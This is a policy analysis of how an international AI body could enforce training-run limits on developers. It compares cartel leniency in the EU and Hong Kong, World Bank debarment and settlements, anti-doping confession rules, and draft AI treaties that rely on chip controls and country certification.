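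The EU's powers come from treaties, so states could in principle give an AI body similar ones. They could write binding rules for developers, set up a tribunal and promise that their own courts would enforce its fines. The 1965 convention on investment disputes, known as the ICSID Convention, is a precedent outside Europe for that promise. It requires member states to enforce the sums that arbitrators award as if their own courts had ordered them. But the AI body could collect fines only from assets within member states. If the United States and China both joined, it could reach most of the leading developers. If either stayed out, it could collect from that country's developers only what they owned or earned elsewhere.

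Setting a large enough fine would also be difficult. The Commission's method starts from sales, and a developer that kept a forbidden model for internal use would have no sales of it to count. The body could use total turnover instead, but a ceiling might then make the fine too small. In the worked example, the sanction had to exceed $625 million for a developer to benefit from confessing. Under a 10% ceiling, a developer with a turnover of $5 billion would face at most $500 million. The fine would have to be far larger for a model with great commercial or military value, and a government that had backed the breach could reimburse the developer.

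Deposits might solve part of the collection problem. Member states could require a developer to deposit money with the body before starting any large training run, and the body could keep the money if it found a violation. This would be similar to the bank guarantee that the Commission accepts during an appeal, except that the developer would provide it before any offence. Governments would still need to stop developers from training without a deposit. Other international bodies have avoided having to collect money by withholding something they control, as the World Bank does when it bars firms from projects it finances.

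### Leniency where penalties are low or untested

Hong Kong is a useful test of Hammond's view that leniency without prison needs very heavy fines. It copied much of the established model but set a lower ceiling on fines than the EU. When its competition law took full effect in December 2015, it had a leniency policy but no record of enforcement. Hong Kong has no criminal cartel offence, as the Hong Kong Competition Commission's *Anti-Cartel Enforcement Template* (2022) explains, so nobody goes to prison for price-fixing alone. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's turnover in Hong Kong for each year of the offence, up to three years. A company with annual turnover of HK$100 million there and HK$10 billion worldwide could pay at most HK$30 million. Under the EU's ceiling of 10% of worldwide turnover, it could pay HK$1 billion.

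In 2020, the Hong Kong authority brought its first case based on a successful leniency application. Of its first 14 cases, 12 began with complaints, according to the Hong Kong Competition Commission's *Alternatives to Leniency Programmes* (2023). The authority doesn't publish the number of leniency applications it receives. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post, *As Hong Kong re-emerges as a global business hub*, put the total penalties businesses had paid since 2015 at about HK$29 million (less than US$4 million).

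The authority argued that cartel members had no reason to fear an enforcer that had yet to show it could catch them, and that they doubted their partners would confess. It said they also couldn't tell what penalty they would escape, because a separate tribunal decides fines in Hong Kong and the authority could not easily publish a method for calculating them at the outset. It added that no company or lawyer wanted to be the first to test the policy. It did not blame the size of the fines. The authority may prefer these explanations because they don't reflect badly on its policy, but what happened next supports them. It reported a steady increase in applicants once companies had seen others pay heavy penalties while the firm that confessed escaped them. The ceiling on fines was the same in 2026 as in 2017, so a higher maximum can't explain the increase. The authority has not published numbers,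 so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was.

Other features of the system may also have discouraged confessions. An applicant has to sign a written admission, which Competition Policy International (2019) identified as a possible disincentive. Marco Colino attributed this requirement to the division of powers, since the authority has to ask the tribunal to spare the applicant and needs the admission to do so. A company might fear that the document would reach foreign enforcers or customers suing for damages. Beling and Kwan (2026) point out in *A Retrospect of a Decade of Competition Enforcement in Hong Kong* that the tribunal is also expected to require proof beyond reasonable doubt before it imposes a fine. This makes punishment less certain for a company that stays silent.

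Marco Colino thought the low ceiling made leniency less attractive and recommended rewards for confessors. She also noted that more than 98% of Hong Kong's businesses are small or medium-sized. A fine based on local turnover can hurt a firm that sells only in Hong Kong, even if it would be small for a multinational. The same ceiling could therefore work for local cartels but fail for global ones, and leading AI developers are more like the multinationals.

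Leniency programmes often start slowly elsewhere. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, compared applications from 2015 to 2021. Of 13 Latin American and Caribbean jurisdictions with a programme, only three received at least one application every year. Among OECD members, the 20 jurisdictions with the most applications had programmes that were 14 to 17 years old on average, while the least active programmes averaged six years. Lapenta suggested that authorities and businesses need time to learn how to use leniency. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a programme's age from that of the size of penalties, and some of the oldest programmes are in the jurisdictions that punish cartels most heavily.

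Applications also fell by 58% across the OECD over those years, including in places with severe sanctions, and Lapenta found no single cause. Applications have since partly recovered. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016.

An AI body would share Hong Kong's early problems. It would have no record of catching anyone, and developers would not know what penalty to expect. If a separate tribunal decided on sanctions, the body might also be unable to promise much in advance to a developer that confessed. Hong Kong's authority got through its first years by encouraging businesses and the public to complain. Its first bid-rigging case came from someone who attended one of its seminars and realised their organisation had received suspicious bids. An AI body could not rely on complaints of this kind, because a concealed training run would not involve bids that a customer could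 report.

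## Exclusion from a market: the World Bank and anti-doping

An international body has less need for prisons or fines if it controls something offenders want. The World Bank finances projects such as roads and clinics in developing countries, and companies compete for the contracts. It can bar a company that cheats from every project it finances, which is called debarment. Sports authorities can similarly ban an athlete who dopes from competing. Both systems offer lighter penalties to offenders who confess, but on different terms from US leniency.

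### How the World Bank debars a company

The Bank began sanctioning companies in 1996 but had concluded only 18 cases by 2002, according to *The World Bank's Sanctions System*, an account by Bank officials (Dubois, Fielder and colleagues, 2018). In 2007 the Bank adopted the two-stage procedure it still uses, which covers fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion and obstruction of an investigation.

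A case usually starts with an allegation to the Bank's investigators. They received 4,268 complaints in the year to June 2025 and opened 65 investigations into outside parties, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026). The investigators have no police powers, but companies that bid for Bank-financed contracts agree to let the Bank inspect their records, and blocking an inspection can count as obstruction. The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* (2025) lists a company in Azerbaijan that the Bank debarred for at least two years and eight months for obstruction alone. An AI body that couldn't force entry to a data centre could likewise make it an offence to turn inspectors away, provided it had something to withhold from the developer.

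If the investigators think a company more likely than not broke the rules, they show the company their evidence and ask for an explanation. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they can send the case to the Bank's Suspension and Debarment Officer, who makes the first decision. If the officer finds the evidence sufficient, the officer notifies the company and recommends a sanction. When the recommended sanction is a debarment of six months or more, the company immediately loses access to new contracts, so it has little to gain by dragging out the case.

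The company then has 90 days to appeal to a Sanctions Board, whose seven members all come from outside the Bank. The Board considers the evidence afresh, and its decision is final. Over the past decade, appeals have taken about ten months on average. If the company doesn't appeal, the recommended sanction takes effect.

Debarment covers new contracts and leaves existing ones in place. It normally comes with conditions for release, so the stated length is only a minimum. A company usually has to show that it has adopted an effective programme for preventing misconduct, and it stays debarred until the Bank's compliance office is satisfied. In fiscal 2025 that office dealt with 101 sanctioned parties and released 18. One of those released was a state-owned highway company from East Asia and the Pacific that had been under sanction for more than ten years.

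Other development banks may also enforce the debarment. Under a 2010 agreement, the World Bank and the main development banks for Asia, Africa, Europe and the Americas recognise one another's public debarments if they last longer than a year. According to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Debars China Railway 20th Bureau Group Corporation Ltd* (2026), the African Development Bank debarred China Railway 20th Bureau Group in September 2026 for 13 months, which is just over the threshold.

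Cross-debarment, in which other banks recognize a debarment, can greatly increase the cost of being caught. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year in profit from World Bank contracts and $15 million from those of the other four banks. A two-year debarment by the World Bank alone would cost it $20 million, but cross-debarment would raise that to $50 million. This more than doubles S in the inequality for when confession is worthwhile. The chance that the sanction is carried out, e, is also close to one, because the banks control their own money and don't need a court or a government to collect anything.

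### Who settled in fiscal 2025

Any company under investigation can negotiate a settlement with the Bank's investigators at any point until the case is finally decided. According to Dubois and colleagues, a company that settles gets a lighter sanction than if it fought the case, and knows the sanction in advance. In return it cooperates and supplies information that the Bank can use against others. The Bank's chief lawyer reviews the agreement, and the Suspension and Debarment Officer checks that the company signed it freely and that its terms are broadly in line with the Bank's sanctioning rules.

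The Bank names the parties it sanctions, so anyone can count how their cases ended. The table gives the results for fiscal 2025.

| How the case ended | Parties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 20 | 16 debarred for at least 15 to 65 months; 4 stayed eligible on conditions |
| First decision, with no appeal | 12 | All debarred for at least 18 to 54 months |
| Appeal to the Sanctions Board | 3 | None found liable |
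| Cross-debarment | 20 | Debarred for 18 months to 11 years |

Mayer Brown gives the number of settlement agreements that investigators submitted that year as 19 in one place and 20 in another. The table's figure of 20 comes from the Bank's own lists and counts the people and organisations it sanctioned.

The median minimum debarment was 21 months for parties that settled and were debarred, compared with 28 months for those that did not contest the first decision. This doesn't prove that settling shortened debarments, because the offences differed and the parties most willing to settle may have done less wrong. Contesting a case could also succeed, as the Sanctions Board cleared all three parties whose appeals it decided. Over the longer period from fiscal 2007 to 2025, the Bank sanctioned 850 parties in public-sector projects, of which 263 (31%) had settled.

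These settlements are closer to US plea bargains than to US leniency. A company can settle even after investigators have strong evidence, and it doesn't have to be the first to do so. In May 2011, for example, the Bank's investigators approached Oxford University Press about its textbook contracts in Africa. The publisher acknowledged that two of its subsidiaries had made improper payments to officials, and it settled.

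Another settlement shows that a body without the power to fine can still get money from an offender. Around 2002, Alstom paid €110,000 to a company controlled by a former Zambian official for consultancy work that nobody did. Under its 2012 settlement, two Alstom subsidiaries accepted a three-year debarment and agreed to pay about $9.5 million in restitution, according to the World Bank's *Annual Report 2012* (2012). The parent company and its other affiliates could keep bidding for Bank-financed contracts as long as they met the Bank's conditions. Alstom presumably agreed to pay because losing those contracts would have cost it more.

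### An offer to companies that came forward first

In August 2006 the Bank introduced its Voluntary Disclosure Program, which was closer to antitrust leniency. The Bank had earlier described its plans as similar to programmes in the United States, the European Union and Australia, according to Scoop's *Further Step In Anti-Corruption Fight*. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) thought the Antitrust Division's programme was the only equivalent amnesty that the US Department of Justice offered.

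A company could join only if it was not already under investigation. In its announcement, the World Bank (2006) ruled out companies that it was itself investigating. An article in International Government Contractor, which Pascale Dubois co-wrote while she was acting manager of the programme, also ruled out those under active investigation in any relevant country.

The company could not negotiate the terms, which were standard. It had to stop the misconduct at once. Within 30 days it gave the Bank a list of all its Bank-related contracts from the previous five years, and it then sorted them into "tainted" and "untainted" ones. The Bank checked a sample of those the company had called untainted. The company had six months to investigate the tainted contracts, by searching its files and interviewing staff, and to report everything it found. The Bank, or a reviewer the company paid for, then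 checked the report against some of the contracts.

The company also had to adopt a compliance programme. It paid for an independent monitor, who reported to the Bank every year for three years and could visit without warning. In return, the Bank did not debar the company for what it had disclosed, let it keep bidding for contracts, and kept its identity confidential.

Unlike the US programme, the World Bank's could in principle admit every company that had rigged a bid together, not just the first to come forward. Companies still had some reason to hurry, because each participant had to report any misconduct it knew of by other firms, and those firms became ineligible if the Bank then opened an investigation into them. A company that had committed fraud on its own could also join, so an AI body could use a similar rule for a breach involving only one party.

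A company that broke the terms by hiding misconduct, committing more of it or failing to cooperate with the monitor faced a public debarment of ten years. The terms made an exception for employees who deliberately broke company policy for their own benefit and hid it from their managers. The longest debarment in the Bank's own cases in fiscal 2025 was five years and five months, so a company that joined and then broke the rules could end up worse off than one that said nothing and was caught. The threat gave participants a strong reason to confess fully, but it may have put others off joining.

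Participants also had to pay for the investigation and the monitor, and they could still be prosecuted in any country where they had broken the law. Dubois objected to the word "immunity" for this reason in the World Bank's *Voluntary disclosure to fight corruption*. The Bank did promise not to pass participants' information to national prosecutors, even if the US Department of Justice asked for it, partly for safety, since it had no witness protection to offer.

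Confidentiality was limited, because the Bank told borrowing governments what it had learned, including the names of officials who had taken bribes, according to CorpWatch's *Firms admit paying bribes in World Bank program*. An official who had dealt with only a few companies might have guessed which one had informed the Bank. An AI body would have a similar problem. Only a handful of developers can carry out the largest training runs, so almost any useful description of a forbidden run could identify the developer that reported it.

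It is hard to say whether the programme worked. Dubois told an interviewer that a "healthy" number of companies had admitted paying bribes, but gave no figure, and no total appears to be public. The World Bank's investigators said in 2012 that they were still taking applicants, though only in "exceptional and narrowly defined circumstances", and that recent changes had brought them useful information more quickly. It is unclear whether the programme still accepts companies. The 2018 account by Dubois and four colleagues discusses settlements in detail but doesn't mention the programme. The programme shows that an international body can make this kind of offer, but it provides no public evidence that many companies will accept.

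### A Chinese state-owned company settles

China National Technical Import & Export Corporation (CNTIC) is a state-owned company in Beijing that trades in technology and carries out engineering projects. On 27 May 2026 the World Bank (2026) announced that it had debarred CNTIC for 18 months over fraud in three electricity projects, in Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Maldives. In its bids, the company had failed to disclose other contracts it was committed to, current and past lawsuits, and commissions it planned to pay third parties. It had also misrepresented key staff on the project in Pakistan.

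CNTIC acknowledged responsibility in a settlement, and the Bank shortened the debarment because the company had cooperated and taken voluntary steps to put things right. Before CNTIC can bid again, it has to develop a compliance programme that meets the Bank's guidelines. It also promised to keep cooperating with the investigators. The debarment is long enough for the other development banks to recognise it.

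The case is relevant to AI because a company owned by a powerful state accepted a penalty from an international body that couldn't fine it or arrest its managers. But CNTIC settled a case, and the announcement doesn't say that it came forward first. CNTIC may have admitted only what the Bank could already prove. The announcement also doesn't say how long the debarment would have been if CNTIC hadn't cooperated, so the benefit of cooperating is unknown.

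The Chinese government also had little reason to object. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it ordered the fraud, and state-owned companies that compete for contracts abroad benefit from becoming eligible to bid again. But a government that had ordered a forbidden training run might rather lose access to the market than let its developer confess.

### When the offender doesn't need the market

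Debarment threatens only companies that want development-bank contracts. A company that earns 2% of its profit from them can give them up, while one that earns half may not survive a long debarment. The Bank also can't make the sanction harsher for a company that has stopped bidding.

This limit may become more important in China. The Bank plans to end its lending to the country by 2031, after which a company that works only in China will have no World Bank contracts to lose. The effect on Chinese companies that work abroad should be smaller. From fiscal 2007 to 2025, the Bank sanctioned 87 parties from China, more than from any other country, but only 48 of its sanctions concerned projects in China. It must therefore have sanctioned at least 39 of the Chinese parties over projects elsewhere, as it did CNTIC.

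Those companies can also get work from China's own state banks, which finance construction abroad and aren't bound by a World Bank debarment. But the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) does follow other development banks' debarments, according to Dubois and colleagues. A company would therefore gain little by moving from one international lender to another. The World Bank Group Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026) reported that the AIIB hosted a conference in November 2025 at which the banks' appeal bodies discussed how to harmonise their rules.

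AI developers don't depend on development banks, so an AI body would need to control something they do need, such as access to advanced chips. Even then, exclusion might come too late, because a developer cut off from new chips would keep the ones it had and any model it had already trained, just as a debarred builder keeps its existing contracts.

### Shorter bans for athletes who give evidence

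Anti-doping authorities use exclusion against individuals. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, maintains a code that international sports federations and national anti-doping agencies apply. These bodies recognise one another's bans, so an athlete banned from cycling can't take up competitive rowing. The usual ban for deliberate doping is four years, which can be most of an athlete's career.

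Under the code in force in 2026, an athlete who admits doping before the authorities have any other evidence can have the ban cut by up to half. An athlete who provides "substantial assistance" can have up to three-quarters of it suspended. This requires the athlete to disclose everything they know in a signed statement or recorded interview and cooperate with the resulting cases. The information must also lead to a result, usually a case against someone else. On a four-year ban, a confession alone can remove up to two years, and substantial assistance can suspend up to three. If the athlete stops cooperating, the authorities can restore the suspended part. The athlete normally still loses the medals and results won by doping, which are G in the inequality.

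In exceptional cases WADA can agree to no ban at all, let the athlete keep prize money, and withhold the violation from the public. It can also approve an agreement that limits or delays disclosure of the athlete's help, which protects the athlete and any ongoing investigation.

Secrecy of this kind can be unfair to other competitors. In 2024 WADA revealed that the US Anti-Doping Agency had let at least three athletes who had committed serious violations keep competing for years while they worked as undercover informants. WADA said that the code didn't permit this. The US agency defended the practice as a way of catching the people who supplied and organised doping. Rivals had competed against these athletes without knowing what they had done. If an AI body secretly let a developer that had confessed keep using a forbidden model, law-abiding developers would also be competing against a violator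 without knowing it.

The offer can work well when several people have evidence against one another. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency charged the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who had won the Tour de France seven times. The agency is a private organisation and can't compel witnesses to testify, but several of Armstrong's former teammates admitted doping and described what they had seen. Riders who would normally have been banned for two years were banned for six months, the largest reduction the code then allowed in ordinary cases. Armstrong did not contest the charges and was banned for life.

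The riders' situation resembled a joint breach, and none of them had to be first to get a shorter ban. However, leniency may not be the only reason they cooperated. US federal agents had already spent nearly two years investigating the team, and some of the riders had talked to them. Lying to a federal agent is a crime, so it would have been risky for those riders to give the anti-doping agency a different account.

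### Confession when the state runs the scheme

Russia's doping programme was a state-backed breach of anti-doping rules. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for the Russian anti-doping agency, began sending information about it to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2010. WADA had no power of its own to investigate until 2015, and for years little came of his reports. His wife Yuliya Stepanova, an 800-metre runner who had been banned for doping, secretly recorded athletes and coaches talking about drugs. The couple took their evidence to a German broadcaster, which showed it in December 2014, and they left Russia.

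A WADA commission confirmed much of their account in November 2015, and the world governing body for athletics suspended Russia's athletics federation. That month Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, fled to the United States. In May 2016 he described how he and members of the security service had swapped athletes' urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, passing the bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, concluded that the sports ministry had directed a wider scheme with the security service's help, and that more than 1,000 athletes had been involved in or benefited from it.

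These witnesses suffered heavily for speaking out. The Kremlin's spokesman called Stepanova a Judas, and she and her husband lived in hiding in the United States. A Moscow court ordered Rodchenkov's arrest in his absence. WADA could shorten a ban, but it couldn't protect anyone who stayed in Russia or make up for the loss of a home and career. R in the inequality was so large that a shorter ban could hardly have persuaded them to speak out.

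The sports authorities added to Stepanova's losses. World athletics officials agreed that she could compete as a neutral because she had exposed doping in Russia. The International Olympic Committee still kept her out of the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, citing her earlier doping ban, while more than 270 other Russians took part. An AI body might face a similar choice if it excluded all of a country's developers after a state-backed breach. It would have to decide whether to exempt a developer that had confessed or punish it with the rest.

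One Russian athlete, the marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova, did gain from the rules on substantial assistance. She had paid about €450,000 to have suspicious blood results covered up so that she could run at the 2012 Olympics, but the authorities banned her anyway in 2014. She then gave evidence about the payments, which shortened her 38-month ban by seven months. In January 2016, athletics' ethics panel banned three people for life over the affair, including a former head of the Russian federation. This fits Spagnolo's account of corrupt deals, in which the party that has paid may report the other when the deal falls through. Besides wanting a shorter ban, Shobukhova had a grievance against the officials who had taken her money.

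Inside information didn't always lead to lasting penalties. The International Olympic Committee disqualified dozens of Russians from the Sochi Games, relying partly on Rodchenkov's testimony. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears such appeals, overturned the sanctions against 28 of them because there was too little evidence against each of them. Rodchenkov could explain how the scheme worked, but proving who had taken part required records still in Moscow.

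WADA tried to get those records by using access to sport as leverage. It had suspended Russia's anti-doping agency in 2015 and at first insisted that Russia accept McLaren's findings before the agency could be reinstated. In 2018 it settled for the sports ministry's acceptance of a separate Olympic report, which blamed ministry officials but found no proof that the country's highest authorities were involved. WADA lifted the suspension that September, on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data.

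WADA received the data in January 2019, and its experts found that somebody had deleted test results and planted fake messages to make Rodchenkov look like an extortionist. WADA imposed new four-year sanctions, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut to two years. Russian athletes could still enter the next two Olympics, but without their flag or anthem.

Even so, the pressure produced evidence as well as Russia's limited admission. Sports authorities eventually used the data that Russia handed over, and the samples that followed, to sanction some 200 athletes. A whistleblower had already given WADA an earlier copy of the laboratory's database, which helped it spot the changes. A state-backed AI developer would probably have fewer people outside the country who could supply a copy to compare with the official one.

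## Access to chips and markets under proposed AI agreements

The World Bank can debar a company because it controls money that the company wants. An AI body would need a similar hold over developers, and several proposals would base it on access to AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models. Developers need thousands of them, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

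Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic calculations that chips perform), a limit some developers were already exceeding in 2025. Smaller runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, but the draft specifies who could do what after a breach.

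### Who would carry out each sanction

Article VI of the draft covers the supply of chips. A technical body coordinates tracking of every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Sales between member states are presumed approved, while sales to non-members are presumed denied. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, because a country that acquired it could keep producing chips for years after leaving the agreement. Even transfers between members need the consent of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement.

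Under Article V, the technical body must also approve each transfer of chips in advance. It could presumably refuse deliveries to a developer that had broken the rules, but the draft doesn't say that such a developer would lose its presumption of approval.

Article VII partly deals with the chips an offender already has. If the technical body can't verify what a group of chips is doing, their operator has to switch them off. The article also allows for chips that the Council could disable remotely, but Scher and colleagues thought secure versions of this technology were probably two to five years away.

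Under Article XI, one state can notify another of a concern, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Council can take it up. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, require the state to surrender AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions."

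Article XII leaves action against dangerous breaches to individual states. A member with credible evidence of such a breach should normally start with measures such as trade restrictions or visa bans. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It doesn't need the Council's permission, but the Council reviews the action and can penalise a state that went too far.

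| Measure | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a training run | Technical body, or either the American or the Chinese inspectors | Inspectors and the home state | Developer |
| Refusing a delivery of chips | Technical body, subject to a veto | The states where the seller and buyer are based | Developer |
| Switching off chips | Technical body, subject to a veto | The operator, with inspectors checking | Developer |
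| More monitoring, or surrender of hardware | Council | The accused state | The state, and through it its developers |
| Call for sanctions | Council | States that choose to respond | The accused state |
| Trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans | Any member state | The same state | A state, a company or individuals |
| Sabotage, seizure or military force | Any member state | The same state | The data centre's owner and the state around it |

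Article XI applies only to states, so if the Council ordered a country to surrender hardware, the developer would lose its chips only when its own government took them. The refusals in the first two rows of the table affect a developer more directly. They resemble debarment because the technical body withholds something instead of having to collect it. They would also suit leniency best, since the body that withholds an approval can offer to restore it.

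### Punishing the United States or China

The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may later add others. It takes active decisions by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body. Council members also pay for the regular budget. The article on voting does not exclude an accused state, so a finding against the United States or China would apparently need that country's own agreement.

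Nearly all the developers that matter are in these two countries. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* attributes most of the largest training runs to three American laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and lists six comparable Chinese companies. The Council could act against a developer in a third country, but the governments of the developers most able to break the rules could veto action against them.

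The veto wouldn't protect every offender. In a lone breach, the developer would have deceived its own government, which might be glad to see it punished. The same could be true of a joint breach by an American and a Chinese company. In a state-backed breach, the home state would almost certainly use its veto, and the other power could only act alone under Article XII. That power could offer relief from its own measures to anyone who confessed, but it couldn't make promises on the Council's behalf.

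Governments had a similar problem with trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which let a country that lost a dispute block the ruling. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced that system in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An AI council could treat an independent panel's findings the same way. A powerful state might still find another way to resist, as the United States did when it refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals court, which from December 2019 had too few to hear cases.

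### Certifying countries instead of developers

In 2023 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries that meet minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods produced using AI from uncertified countries at any stage of the supply chain. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. The organisation would only have to issue and withdraw certificates, and its members' customs and export agencies would enforce the trade restrictions.

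Withdrawing a country's certificate would punish all its developers, including those that had followed the rules. That would give them a reason to demand better oversight from their government, but it could also discourage confession. If a developer's confession put the national certificate at risk, its government and its competitors would want it to keep quiet. The organisation could avoid this by treating a promptly reported breach as evidence that a country's oversight worked, and withdrawing the certificate only if the government hid or ignored breaches.

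Certification could also affect American developers, which chip controls probably couldn't do. No other country could easily cut off their chip supply, but a large market such as the European Union could ban imports of their products. A ban would matter less to a developer that kept its forbidden model for internal or military use.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had some of these features. It sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. According to an article on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog, a country in the middle tier could receive the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027. Its government could double that by agreeing to align its export controls with American security standards. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of country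 tiers and using chips as leverage.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes making such controls international. His Secure Chips Agreement would build on existing export controls, and an international agency would monitor national AI rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relies more on permission to train. Its proposed treaty would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause the development of any model above a computing threshold if the risks were unacceptable.

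### Proposals from 2026

Much of the 2026 debate is about whether the United States and China would accept limits at all. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in November that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they added that states could constrain AI development in ways that can be verified and independently audited. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggested giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for new monitoring technology. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argued that shared warning signs and "enforceable brakes" could make a pact work even without trust.

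Critics doubt that China would comply with an agreement. In July NIPP (2026), a US national-security think tank, published an argument that Beijing wants AI arms control because American courts would enforce the rules in the United States while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese developers ignored them. If Martin and Kelly are right that restraint serves both governments, the main offenders would be developers acting against their own state's wishes, and that state might welcome their confessions under a leniency program. If the critics are right, the serious breaches would be state-backed, and keeping its chip supply would be a weak reason for a developer to betray its own government.

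In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in October that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get an agreement that binds both countries. To deter breaches once China had joined, the United States would have to be just as willing to restrict trade with a fellow member.

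Governments have moved more slowly than the proposals. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two presidents agreed to this in Shenzhen in November, but neither side explained how it would work. Talks between the two countries will take at least one to two years and will probably produce several overlapping arrangements rather than a single treaty, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In that case, the body that received a confession might not control access to chips.

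### Who controls the chips now

Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print these processors' finest circuits. Two or three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need.

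Taiwan would be an awkward participant because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States has the most influence over this supply chain. According to Völkerrechtsblog, foreign chip companies follow American export rules even where the law doesn't require it, because refusing would cost them too much. An AI body that threatened to cut off chips would therefore rely mainly on the United States. The United States could carry out the threat against a Chinese developer, but only its allies could carry it out against an American one, and they would have strong reasons not to.

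China can also retaliate. The Asia Society says China's licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals has turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. Washington blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed sales again. The Rhodium Group interpreted the reversal partly as an admission that Chinese pressure was working.

### How far Chinese production weakens the threat

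In an October 2025 interview summarised in the TBPN Digest (2025), Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, estimated that China could make 1% to 4% as many 7-nanometre chips as the United States. He thought it made no meaningful number of more advanced chips, which generally have smaller nanometre numbers. If China's capacity doubled every year and America's stood still, China would need about five to seven years to catch up in quantity. But this relies on one person's estimate, which is more than a year old and doesn't cover chips that China already has or smuggles in.

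The threat could lose much of its force even if China didn't catch up. Suppose, with invented figures, that foreign chips are worth $500 million a year to a Chinese developer and that it would lose three years' supply for a breach. The sanction is then $1.5 billion, well above the $625 million needed to make confession worthwhile in the earlier example. If Chinese chips could replace 40% of the lost value, the sanction would fall to $900 million, still enough. If they could replace 60%, it would fall to $600 million, which is too little.

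Cutting off supplies also wouldn't prevent a forbidden training run by a developer that already had chips. Scher and colleagues' estimates of training speed imply that 1,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Old chips could also become more useful, because research cited by Scher and colleagues shows that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a developer that lost half its chips to wear during a two-year cut-off could still train a model that would have needed 4.5 times its original capacity before the cut-off. It would still lose business, because its competitors would have improved as well. The draft tries to slow these efficiency gains by restricting research into better training methods.

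Recent US policy has made the threat less believable. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia and other companies could sell high-end chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. A government that earns money from each sale has a reason to let the sales continue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that month that much would depend on how many chips were sold, and that Washington could still limit sales and use each shipment as leverage.

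China's response suggests that it may not value the chips as highly as the plan assumes. Reuters, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, reported that Chinese companies had not completed the purchases because of guidance from Beijing. It attributed this partly to changes on the American side. Under rules issued in January 2026, buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures and wouldn't use the chips for military purposes. Beijing may also have been protecting its own chipmakers. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes an unsettled debate over whether denying China chips slows it down or guarantees Chinese manufacturers a market.

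A chip cut-off therefore looks strongest as a penalty against a Chinese developer that competes commercially and still depends on Nvidia. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that export controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Even so, the threat of a cut-off can encourage a developer to confess if losing the chips would hurt it more than confessing would.

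### When sanctions keep members away

Heavier sanctions make confession more attractive, but they can also discourage states from joining, because an AI body could punish an innocent member by mistake. Suppose membership is worth V, following the rules costs C, and a member that follows them has a probability f of suffering the sanction, S, anyway. An honest member can then expect V − C − f × S. If staying outside is worth zero, joining pays only when

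S < (V − C) / f.

With invented values of V = $0.48 billion, C = $0.20 billion and f = 0.06, the highest sanction an honest member would accept is (V − C) / f, or about $4.67 billion. If the body halved f, its rate of mistakes, that maximum would double to $9.33 billion. If V, the value of membership, were halved instead, the maximum would fall to about $670 million. If V were below C, an honest member would not accept any sanction, however small.

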